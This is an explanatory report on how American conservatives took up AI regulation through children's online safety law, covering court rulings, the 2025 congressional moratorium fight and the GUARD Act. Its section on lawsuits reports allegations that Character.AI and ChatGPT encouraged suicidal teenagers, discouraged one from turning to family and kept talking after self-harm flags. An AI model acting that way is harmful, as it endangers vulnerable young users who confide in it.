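# Child safety and American conservatives' entry into AI regulation

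## American conservatives and children's technology law before AI

Since 2025 American conservatives have disagreed about whether government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump's administration, which took office that January, wants few rules for AI companies and would prefer that states write none. Many conservative organisations that support Trump on most issues have pressed for AI laws anyway, and a main reason they give is to protect children.

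Most of the conservatives who took up AI regulation already had experience with children's technology law. Between 2022 and 2025, Republican state legislatures passed laws on pornography sites, social media and app stores, and the United States Senate passed a children's online safety bill almost unanimously. Four legal tools from those years recur in AI bills. Age verification requires a service to check a user's age before giving access. Parental consent rules require a parent's permission before a minor can use a service. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users. A private right of action lets injured people sue a company without waiting for the government to act.

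### The parts of the right

Pro-family groups judge policy first by its effect on children, marriage and parents. They include two research organisations, the Institute for Family Studies and the Ethics and Public Policy Center, and a campaigning group, the American Principles Project. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which grew out of a religious campaign against obscenity, works closely with them, as does the Digital Childhood Institute in Utah. These groups want parents to have the final say over what a child downloads or talks to, and companies to pay when their products do harm. The Alliance for a Better Future, a later coalition on AI, belongs to this part of the right.

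Populists start from distrust of large companies. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is their most active legislator on technology, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a daily political show, is probably their most vocal advocate. The think tank American Compass supplies much of the economic argument. Populists want technology companies to lose legal protections and face jury trials, and they worry about workers' jobs as well as children.

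The deregulatory right wants few AI rules, set nationally. Its members include David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas. They usually argue that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies in a race with China. They do not oppose all child safety law, and Cruz has co-written some.

Libertarians often end up on the same side for older reasons. They object to any government's power over speech and private data. Their national institutions include the Cato Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Reason and TechFreedom. All four signed a brief against Texas's app store law, according to *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Paxton* (2026), a notice from the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group that also signed the brief.

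Some people fit more than one of these labels. Joel Thayer, president of the Digital Progress Institute, wants strong protections for children and also takes the case for national uniformity seriously.

### State law, federal law and preemption

Each American state has its own legislature, which can make law on almost any subject unless the Constitution or a federal law prevents it. For a bill to become federal law, both chambers of Congress must pass the same text and the president must normally sign it. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome delaying tactics. When federal and state laws conflict, the federal law prevails. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

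Congress decides how much state law a federal law overrides. Thayer (2026), in *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety*, lays out the options. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further, as the federal minimum wage does. Conflict preemption removes only state laws that directly interfere with the federal one. Field preemption largely closes the subject to the states, as in airline safety. A moratorium, in the AI debate, bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, and Congress can impose one without writing replacement rules. Thayer objects to a moratorium without such rules. He sees preemption as a bargain in which "broader preemption demands broader federal protections."

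An executive order is weaker than a federal statute. It cannot cancel a state law, and the next president can revoke it. A president can use one to direct the Justice Department to sue a state, or to have federal agencies attach conditions to grants where Congress has left them that choice.

Courts have done more than Congress to decide the fate of children's technology laws. The First Amendment to the Constitution protects speech from government restriction, and companies regularly invoke it to ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while the case proceeds. The outcome depends heavily on which test the judge applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it, and most laws fail. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a law that does not burden substantially more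 speech than necessary, and many laws survive it.

### Age checks on pornography sites

Louisiana's legislature passed the first of the current age verification laws in 2022. The law covered websites on which more than a third of the material is pornographic, and it made sites that didn't verify visitors' ages liable for damages. More than twenty states passed similar laws within about three years. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, sued Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, over that state's version, House Bill 1181, and the case reached the Supreme Court.

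Precedent favoured the industry. In *Reno* (1997) and *Ashcroft* (2004), the Supreme Court had ruled against laws Congress passed in the 1990s to keep minors away from online pornography. At that time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, online age checks did not seem to be the least restrictive means available. The trial judge in the Texas case therefore applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. In March 2024, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, lifted the block on the age check but kept it on the law's compulsory health warnings.

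In June 2025 the Supreme Court sided with Texas, six to three, over the state's age-verification law. Justice Clarence Thomas held that the law deserved only intermediate scrutiny because it "only incidentally burdens the protected speech of adults" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*). SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law impedes adults from seeing speech they have a right to see, and does so because of the speech's content. Under ordinary doctrine, such a law is subject to strict scrutiny.

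FIRE, a free speech organisation, argues that the decision should matter only for material that the state may lawfully keep from minors, such as pornography. A chatbot that helps with algebra and occasionally produces sexual content mostly falls outside that category, so on this reading the ruling offers limited support for a law that requires an age check to use the product at all.

Legislators still copied age checks into AI bills. States had produced nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank generally wary of technology regulation. Ambrose criticizes many of them for copying age verification, content restrictions and outright bans from social media law, where she thinks these measures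 had already failed. She proposes that parents set a "child flag" once on a device and that apps be required to respect it. Adults would not have to prove their age, but the flag is optional, so it would protect only children whose parents turn it on.

### Utah's social media laws

Social media was a harder target than pornography sites, which had few defenders in conservative politics. Utah was the first state to act. In March 2023 Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, signed two bills. The first required social media companies to verify the age of Utah residents with accounts and obtain a parent's consent for anyone under 18. It also shut minors out between 10:30 p.m. and 6:30 a.m., as CBS News' *Kids to require parental consent to access social media apps* reported. The second, which included a private right of action, prohibited features that cause a minor to become addicted to a platform.

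Plaintiffs must normally prove harm. According to State of Reform, a health policy news site, courts hearing lawsuits under the Utah bill would instead presume that a user under 16 had suffered harm unless the company proved otherwise.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Snapchat, sued, and in 2024 the legislature repealed the 2023 law and replaced it with one that required age checks and strict default privacy settings for minors and banned design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Judge Robert Shelby blocked the new law that September, three weeks before it was due to take effect. He accepted that the state meant well but held that the law regulated speech based on its content and could not meet the legal standard for such laws. Cox told reporters that the fight was "a battle worth waging" (Fortune, 2024).

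On appeal, Utah argued that its law concerned a platform's structure and would apply the same way whatever people said there. *Utah urges court to reinstate social media law for minors* reports that Judge Jerome Holmes doubted the distinction, saying "Those two things aren't binary", since a structural definition can still capture content. His point also applies to AI. A chatbot's design is largely a matter of what it says, so a legislator who wants to regulate the product without regulating its speech has even less room than Utah had.

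Other states have done better recently. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit revived an Ohio law that requires parental consent for social media users under 16. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio's Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026) reported that the court reasoned in part that NetChoice is not the right party to litigate children's rights. That reasoning is a procedural win for the state and offers little evidence about whether such laws are sound. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law Restricting Under-16-Year-Old Social Media* (2026) reported that in October the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law on the same age group. NetChoice had won most of its earlier cases like these.

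AI bills adopted Utah's combination of parental authority and limits on addictive design. The CHATBOT Act, which Cruz and the Democratic senator Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits on a chatbot and switch off its rewards and push notifications.

### KOSA and the Take It Down Act

Congress took a different approach in the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in 2022. They wrote it after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. The bill's main provision is a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable care when designing features to prevent listed harms to minors, including eating disorders, compulsive use and sexual exploitation. The Federal Trade Commission,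 the national consumer protection agency, would enforce the duty. The bill does not require age verification or give parents a right to sue.

On 30 July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3, in a package with a children's privacy bill. Two of the three opponents were Republicans with libertarian leanings, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Mike Lee of Utah. Lee nevertheless sponsors federal bills for age checks on pornography sites and parental consent in app stores. It is clear whether a company has checked users' ages, but a duty of care leaves a federal agency to judge what was reasonable, and some conservatives feared that a future Democratic administration would use that discretion against speech they favour. Speaker Mike Johnson also raised free speech concerns, and the House never voted on the bill in that Congress. It returned in 2026 in a proposed trade for preemption.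 By then Senator Marsha Blackburn had also proposed a duty of care for AI developers.

The Take It Down Act did become law. Cruz wrote it with the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the House approved it 409 to 2 before the president signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It protects adults as well as children and uses none of the four devices. It matters for later cases mostly for political reasons, because a deregulatory senator and a president hostile to AI rules had backed a law against one particular use of AI.

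### The app store laws

In March 2025, Utah became the first state to pass an App Store Accountability Act. The law requires app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, accepts terms of service or makes an in-app purchase. Texas, Louisiana and Alabama have since passed similar laws, and California has passed a modified version, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Utah First State to Amend its App Store Accountability Act*.

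X and other social media companies welcomed the law, which moved responsibility for checking ages away from them, while Apple and Google lobbied hard against it (Deseret News, 2026). Utah's Libertas Institute, a libertarian group, also opposed it, because age checks could compromise online anonymity.

Utah and Texas chose different enforcers, which mattered because companies that want to stop a law before it takes effect need an official they can sue. Texas gave them one by making its attorney general the enforcer. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Apple and Google, sued, as did a student group, and Judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas law in December 2025. He compared it to making every bookstore check each customer's age at the door (quoted in Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*).

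Utah had relied mainly on parents' lawsuits to enforce its law, with a smaller role for state agencies. When CCIA sued there in February 2026, legislators removed the agencies' role, widened the law to cover pre-installed apps and postponed its start to May 2027. In April the attorney general's office confirmed that no government body could enforce the law, and CCIA withdrew its complaint the same day. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Todd Weiler, told Deseret News (2026) that the companies are "terrified of the private right of action." He called the outcome a victory for the law, which slightly overstates it, because no judge has ruled on the law and a company can still raise the First Amendment when the first parent sues. But Utah's law got past the stage where most of these laws had stalled. The right to sue later became one of the most contested parts of AI bills, and Thayer lists it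 as the contribution of the GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots and minors, to any serious federal package.

Texas also won a stay from the Fifth Circuit, which let its law apply during the appeal and explained why on 4 June in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). The panel reasoned that downloading an app is a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because the user provides personal data in exchange and accepts a contract. Commercial speech gets intermediate scrutiny at most, and the panel thought Texas would probably pass that test. It took the test's wording from *Free Speech Coalition*, extending the pornography decision well beyond the limits FIRE had drawn around it. The panel also faulted Pitman for barring Texas from enforcing the law against anyone, not just the parties who had sued. One of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, joined only the sentence granting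 the stay.

On 6 July the Supreme Court declined to intervene, without explanation. The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal itself in August, and Sellers (2026) reported in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks for app* that the outcome might depend on how the law defines an app store. Neither court has upheld the law in a final ruling.

### Why advocates of small government accepted regulation

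Conservatives had campaigned against particular technologies before. *The family and technology* (2025), a WORLD Opinions essay republished by the Ethics and Public Policy Center, lists as targets television shows in the 1980s, video gambling in the 1990s and online pornography after that. It calls the movement's record on technology "ambiguous". More than two dozen conservative leaders had signed a statement that week on a technology agenda for the family, and the essay presents it as the start of a new era.

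The change was easier partly because supporters could describe these laws in terms conservatives already accepted. Weiler argues for the app store law by saying that minors cannot make binding contracts in most of commercial life, and that a phone should be no exception. The Digital Childhood Institute, which helped craft the Utah and Texas laws, likewise asked the Fifth Circuit whether an app should make an agreement with a child without telling a parent. On this account, the state is enforcing an old rule against companies that had found a way round it. Weiler also said, "I think good potential for liability makes good corporate neighbors", and the private right of action fits conservative views because it needs no new agency.

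Libertarians were unpersuaded, and they also appealed to parents. The Associated Press' *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing law requiring age verification* (2026) quotes a filing in which the student group that challenged the Texas law defended the freedom of parents to oversee a child "as they see fit, not as the government tells them". Texas Policy Research's *Fifth Circuit Keeps Texas App Store Law Alive* gives that small-government group's reasons for opposing the bill, which include limited government, free enterprise and the danger of placing state-mandated age checks between Texans and digital marketplaces. The objection to age checks is the better of the two, because a consent rule still leaves the decision with the parent, while an age check applies to every adult who wants an app, including those with no children.

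Pro-family groups have mostly answered by pointing to what happened without such laws. Thayer writes that families now see "many of the same addictive behaviors" in AI services as they did in the social media years, with potentially worse consequences. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Digital Childhood Institute made a similar argument in their brief on the Texas law, and the Fifth Circuit quoted the brief in a footnote. The brief lists sexual extortion, illegal drugs, traffickers, viral challenges and children "encouraged toward self-harm by chatbots" as dangers inside apps that stores had presented as safe for young teenagers.

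## The 2025 votes in Congress on blocking state AI laws

Republican leaders in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. They first tried to include a ten-year moratorium in Trump's tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. In November party leaders considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill, but they had dropped the idea by early December. Many of the conservatives who fought these attempts cited child safety, though seldom as their only reason.

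### How a moratorium entered the budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a pause on state AI laws in 2024, and Cruz floated the idea at a Senate hearing in May 2025. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, then wrote it into his committee's part of the budget bill. Hendrix (2025) reported in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* that Guthrie released the text on a Sunday and that the committee's Republicans advanced it early the next Wednesday, after an attempt to remove the moratorium failed. The vote was 30 to 24 along party lines, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025).

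The moratorium covered existing state laws as well as new ones. The text quoted in The Washington Stand's *A 10-Year AI Moratorium Will Leave Americans 'Manipulated'* (2025) barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last term is broad enough to include the software that picks what a social media user sees next. Before the full House voted, the committee exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that a committee spokesperson linked the change to enforcement against child sexual abuse material. Under this narrow exemption, a state could still prosecute someone who used AI to make abusive images of a child, but it could not enforce a civil rule on what a chatbot company must do when a child mentions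 suicide.

The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* (The Verge) that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted yes, but announced on 3 June that she had not known the bill contained the moratorium. She called the moratorium a violation of states' rights and threatened to vote no if the Senate returned the bill without removing it.

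### The broadband condition

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a tax and spending bill with a simple majority. Every provision must directly affect the budget, and a ban on state laws has no obvious effect on it. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. His version of 5 June added $500 million for AI infrastructure to a federal broadband programme and made states eligible only if they paused their AI rules, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). The Senate parliamentarian, the official who interprets the chamber's rules, accepted the provision on 21 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025).

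The new design gave opponents another argument. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the condition could reach the whole $42.45 billion broadband programme. Cruz still denied this the day before the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Arnold and Bullock (2025), who work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, read the text as Cantwell did and thought a court probably would too. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), the link to broadband backfired. Senators from rural states could now oppose the moratorium to protect broadband funding, even if they had no view on AI.

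### The case for one national rule

Supporters first argued that compliance would be burdensome, because a company that offers a chatbot nationwide has to follow the law of every state where people use it. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling Cruz that it was "very difficult to imagine us figuring out how to comply" with fifty sets of rules.

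Small developers had a stronger claim than OpenAI, which can afford the lawyers. Cruz's staff gathered their statements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for start-ups, wrote there that complying with many states' rules "on a paper-thin budget" shuts new companies out. Two conservative campaigning groups, Americans for Prosperity and the Club for Growth, also backed the provision. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a pause gave the country its best chance of consistent, evidence-based rules.

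Supporters also pointed to competition with China. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-backed American Edge Project, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that a state-by-state system "will only slow us down." Representative Jay Obernolte of California argued that state legislatures had grown attached to their own privacy laws and then obstructed a federal one, so Congress should act before the same thing happened with AI.

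Opponents disputed the size of the problem. In the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, Thierer described a patchwork of over 1,000 AI-related laws. Most were only proposals. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that nearly 100 were in force. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, noted that many industries already work under different state and local rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Republican governors accepted the point about China but did not think it justified giving up protections for their citizens.

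A better reply to the moratorium's supporters was that Congress had nothing to put in place of the state laws. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. That comparison helps the moratorium's opponents, because the European Union had already passed an AI law that covers all its members. Compliance costs are a good argument for a federal law, and many opponents of the moratorium wanted one. But the moratorium would have suspended state rules without requiring Congress to replace them, and companies with ten years' relief from the states would have had little reason to accept federal rules. Jim Steyer, the founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, complained that the moratorium offered "nothing in return at the federal level".

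### What Republican opponents argued

The Family Research Council, an evangelical campaigning group, led its case against the moratorium with harm to children. Its outlet, The Washington Stand, opened its report on the moratorium with AI-generated child pornography and suicides, and told the story of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old Florida boy who killed himself after forming a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Arielle Del Turco, who directs the group's Center for Religious Liberty, said that chatbots and image generators endanger "children, vulnerable people, and families". She also objected to the procedure, saying that members of Congress should debate the matter openly if they wanted to take the power to regulate AI from the states.

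Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counsellor, had just helped pass AI laws that the moratorium threatened. "I just think it's really important that we don't beta-test on our kids," she told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Her usual example was a Texas law on deepfake child pornography. The House had exempted criminal laws from the moratorium, so that law was less exposed than civil rules for chatbots, which the exemption did not cover.

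Other opponents of the moratorium put less emphasis on children. Seventeen Republican governors (2025), among them Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Spencer Cox of Utah, wrote to congressional leaders on 27 June. Their letter mentions children once, in a clause about an Arkansas ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people. Most of it is about states' powers and consumer protection, with some discussion of copyright and people's control over their own likeness. Forty attorneys general from both parties had sent a similar letter in May, warning that a moratorium would deprive consumers of reasonable protections.

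Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, made nearly all of these arguments in one interview with Tony Perkins, the president of the Family Research Council. He said that Congress moves too slowly to keep up with AI, that the federal system is designed for states to act as laboratories, and that a few large companies would fill the vacuum. He pointed to social media, which he said had hurt users, "especially kids", and saw no reason to expect better from AI.

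Populists talked mostly about power and speech. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump, called the moratorium an "AI amnesty" for monopolists. He told Nguyen that AI companies stole copyrights, harmed children for profit and cancelled conservatives. The last complaint went back to the pandemic, when many on the right came to believe that social media companies were suppressing their views. Cruz made his own speech argument, that Democratic states would use AI laws to "mandate woke AI".

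Child advocates also borrowed from conservatives. Two lawyers from a children's advocacy institute in San Diego began *Congress Must Not Undermine State Efforts To Regulate AI Harms to Children*, published in The Fulcrum, by reminding conservatives that they usually leave policy to the states.

### The exception for child safety laws

Cruz tried harder to meet Senator Blackburn's objections than any other Republican's. When she first spoke against the moratorium, at a May hearing on deepfakes, she was thinking of musicians. She wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of a performer's voice. By the end of June she was giving children at least equal weight.

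On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz announced a deal that cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and publicity rights, according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. Blackburn also agreed to the deal because she thought it would make Cruz more likely to advance KOSA, as Politico reported and Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* repeated.

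The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* quotes the exception. It protected a "generally applicable law", such as one on child online safety, only if the law could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models or automated decision systems.

"Generally applicable" normally describes a law that treats AI like everything else, such as a ban on child abuse images in any medium. A law setting rules for chatbot companies regulates AI specifically, and Cantwell argued that such laws would be blocked. A state could have answered that Congress had listed child online safety as an example of a generally applicable law, and a judge might have agreed.

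Even then, the law would have had to pass the burden test. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), published within hours of the text's release, argued that the phrase about burden applied to every item in the long list before it, including child safety, because a comma separated the phrase from the list. A law written to deal with an AI product puts nearly all its burden on AI. The ELVIS Act does so almost by definition, and Arnold and Bullock concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely lose their protection. They also expected that any company facing enforcement could sue to stop it. An attorney general who acted against a chatbot company would then have had to argue about the moratorium in court before addressing the harm to the child.

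Cantwell listed measures she thought the moratorium threatened, including a New York proposal to make chatbots give out a suicide hotline number, a Minnesota proposal to keep minors off companion chatbots, and pending lawsuits against Meta and TikTok over features that allegedly addict children. She overreached by including criminal laws on intimate images, since another passage of the same statement implies that the moratorium exempted criminal penalties. The chatbot proposals were her best examples because they dealt only with AI.

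Thierer, by contrast, thought the deal only spelled out what the moratorium had already exempted, and he predicted that states would stretch the exception to pass AI rules under other names. Some courts might have agreed with him. But the groups that cared about the exception had watched NetChoice keep Utah's social media laws in court since 2023, and an uncertain exemption meant more years of litigation.

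### Blackburn's withdrawal and the vote

The deal lasted a day. Blackburn announced on Monday evening that the text was unacceptable and could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". An hour later, she and Cantwell filed an amendment to strike the whole provision. A fuller statement, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2025), said Congress would have to pass KOSA and a privacy law before any future ban.

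Accounts differ on what changed Blackburn's mind. TIME (2025) mainly credits criticism from people who work on children's online safety. Transformer credits Arnold and Bullock's analysis, which advocacy groups passed to Senate leaders on Monday. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* shows how quickly their interpretation spread. A coalition of more than 130 organisations objected that child safety laws written for new technology "burden AI systems by design".

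Nguyen's account centres on Bannon and Davis. Davis rang Bannon at eight on Monday morning to say the compromise was worse than the original, and took over the first hour of Bannon's show to attack it. He claims 3,000 viewers contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon says he phoned Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she backed out. Her office disputes that he persuaded her.

These explanations are more compatible than the people who gave them suggest. The legal analysis gave Blackburn a reason that followed from terms she had already set, and Bannon's offer made it safer for her to act on it. Davis's complaint that the compromise was worse also matches the lawyers' finding that the new wording weakened exemptions in the earlier text.

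Trump could perhaps have saved the moratorium. Cruz said the president had privately called the deal "a terrific agreement", and lobbyists expected a public endorsement around one in the morning, but none came. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) notes that Trump never said anything specific about the moratorium, although his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had promoted it. The Senate voted after four in the morning. Cruz joined the majority against his own provision, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the budget bill as a whole, voted to keep it.

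The final count understates how close the fight was, because most Republicans switched only after the outcome was clear. Three Republicans, Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, had opposed the moratorium for weeks. With all 47 Democrats they made 50 votes, one short of a majority, and Blackburn would have been the fifty-first. Nguyen does not include Johnson, and so counts a tie after Blackburn's switch that lasted until Susan Collins of Maine signed on. By either count the moratorium came within a vote or two of surviving, and Blackburn had been ready to let it pass once she believed that children and artists were safe.

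Transformer therefore bets that Congress would have passed a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks, such as SB 1047. That 2024 California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, addressed catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. The bet looks sound for Blackburn's vote, but less certain for the governors and for Greene, who objected to Congress taking power from the states on any subject. Still, it is hard to imagine 130 organisations mobilising over a weekend for a bill like SB 1047.

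Thierer attributed his defeat to "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans. That animus is hard to separate from the concern for children, since people like Skrmetti distrusted the companies partly because of what social media had done to the young. Child safety probably decided the vote, in the sense that Blackburn would otherwise have kept to the deal, although she was also concerned about musicians. But child safety did not create the opposition. Without the populists' anger and the issues of broadband money and states' rights, she would have been the only Republican to vote as she did, or nearly so.

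### The defence bill

Guthrie said in the week of the vote that he would look for another way to override state laws. In mid-November Steve Scalise, the second-ranking House Republican, said that leaders were considering using the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, for this, according to NYU Stern's *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025). This time Trump spoke up, attacking "overregulation by the States" on 18 November and calling for "one Federal Standard", as JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported.

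Passing the ban was harder than in June because a defence bill cannot use reconciliation, so the 53 Republicans would have needed at least seven Democrats to reach 60 votes. Senator Schatz promised that Democrats would block the bill if it contained the ban. Republicans were also divided. UnHerd (2025) counted Bannon, Hawley, Paul, Sanders and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida among the opponents, alongside Newsom.

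Children had become more prominent in the argument by then. In September Matthew and Maria Raine had testified to Congress about their 16-year-old son Adam, who took his own life. They said a chatbot had encouraged him, and they were suing OpenAI. When 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress on 25 November, they singled out the risks to children and older people and warned of harmful interactions with users, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban*. The state laws they wanted to keep were still mostly about consumers, including laws on rent-setting software and spam calls.

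Pro-family groups had spent six months organising against the ban. On 5 December the Institute for Family Studies, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Digital Childhood Institute joined Common Sense Media and others in a letter to Trump, published in the Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025). They cited a poll by that institute and YouGov in which Americans opposed preemption by three to one. The groups accepted that a patchwork of laws might slow innovation, but asked for a federal standard on child safety that would be a floor, in Thayer's terms, and leave states free to deal with future threats.

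According to the letter, Republican leaders had just "agreed with us that it was unwise" to put preemption in the defence bill, but this is an advocate's account of its own success. Democratic votes are a simpler explanation for the outcome. Leaders dropped the idea before any vote, so nobody can say how many Republicans would have defected over child safety. Pro-family groups did make it difficult for the party to present the ban on state laws as something only Democrats opposed.

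The White House had drafted an executive order against state AI laws, and the groups wrote to ask Trump not to sign it. He signed it that month. In the order, he instructed his advisers to draft a preemption bill that would spare state laws on child safety.

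## The GUARD Act and AI companions for minors

Hawley opposed both of the 2025 attempts to block state AI laws, and between them, on 28 October, he introduced a federal bill, the GUARD Act. It would bar anyone under 18 from using an AI companion, a chatbot that simulates friendship, romance or another personal relationship. It would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot that engages minors sexually or pushes them towards suicide. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026, but the full Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

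### The lawsuits and the Senate hearing

Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired the founders. According to her complaint, Sewell began using the service in April 2023 and spent months in romantic and sexual conversations with its characters, mainly one based on a queen from *Game of Thrones*. In their last exchange, he told the character that he could "come home" to it, and it urged him to do so.

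Those words do not mention suicide. In an earlier conversation the character had told him not to hurt himself, though in another, according to the complaint, it dismissed his doubts about doing so. Garcia's case therefore rested more on the product's design than on any single message. She argued that Character.AI had offered children a machine that posed as a loving person, without adequate warnings or safeguards.

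Character.AI replied that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it. Legis1, a legislative news service, reports that Character.AI and Google later agreed to settle with Garcia and other families. As a result, no jury will decide what caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court will review Conway's view of chatbots and speech in that case.

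Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died. Adam had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did, and discouraged him from turning to his family. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did nothing to stop the conversations.

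OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused the death. In its answer, the company said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years, that he had bypassed the safeguards in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sets of numbers could be right, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue the conversation that prompted the recommendation. The dispute is about how much ChatGPT's conversations with Adam contributed to his death, and no jury appears to have heard the case yet.

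On 16 September 2025, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to the Judiciary subcommittee that Hawley chairs. Hawley was already investigating Meta, after Reuters reported on internal guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. A third parent, a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe, said her autistic son had harmed himself after months on Character.AI. She said the company had tried to send her claim to private arbitration under terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100.

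Her complaint about arbitration came up again a year later. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill in November 2026 to keep arbitration clauses from applying when a minor is harmed online. Myriam Gilles, a law professor, told the subcommittee that without such a change, a right to sue would be "a right in name only".

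Parents also attended the committee vote on the GUARD Act. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's office, describes them as the parents of children who died or hurt themselves "at the direction of AI chatbots". The evidence in either case does not support so strong a description. The families alleged that chatbots encouraged, isolated or failed to protect their children, and the companies contested these allegations.

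### What the bill requires

The *GUARD Act* (2026), in the version Hawley put to the committee, defines a chatbot as a service that accepts open-ended input and generates responses its maker has not fully scripted. The definition excludes services that give only limited replies and cannot operate outside a narrow purpose, such as an airline's booking assistant.

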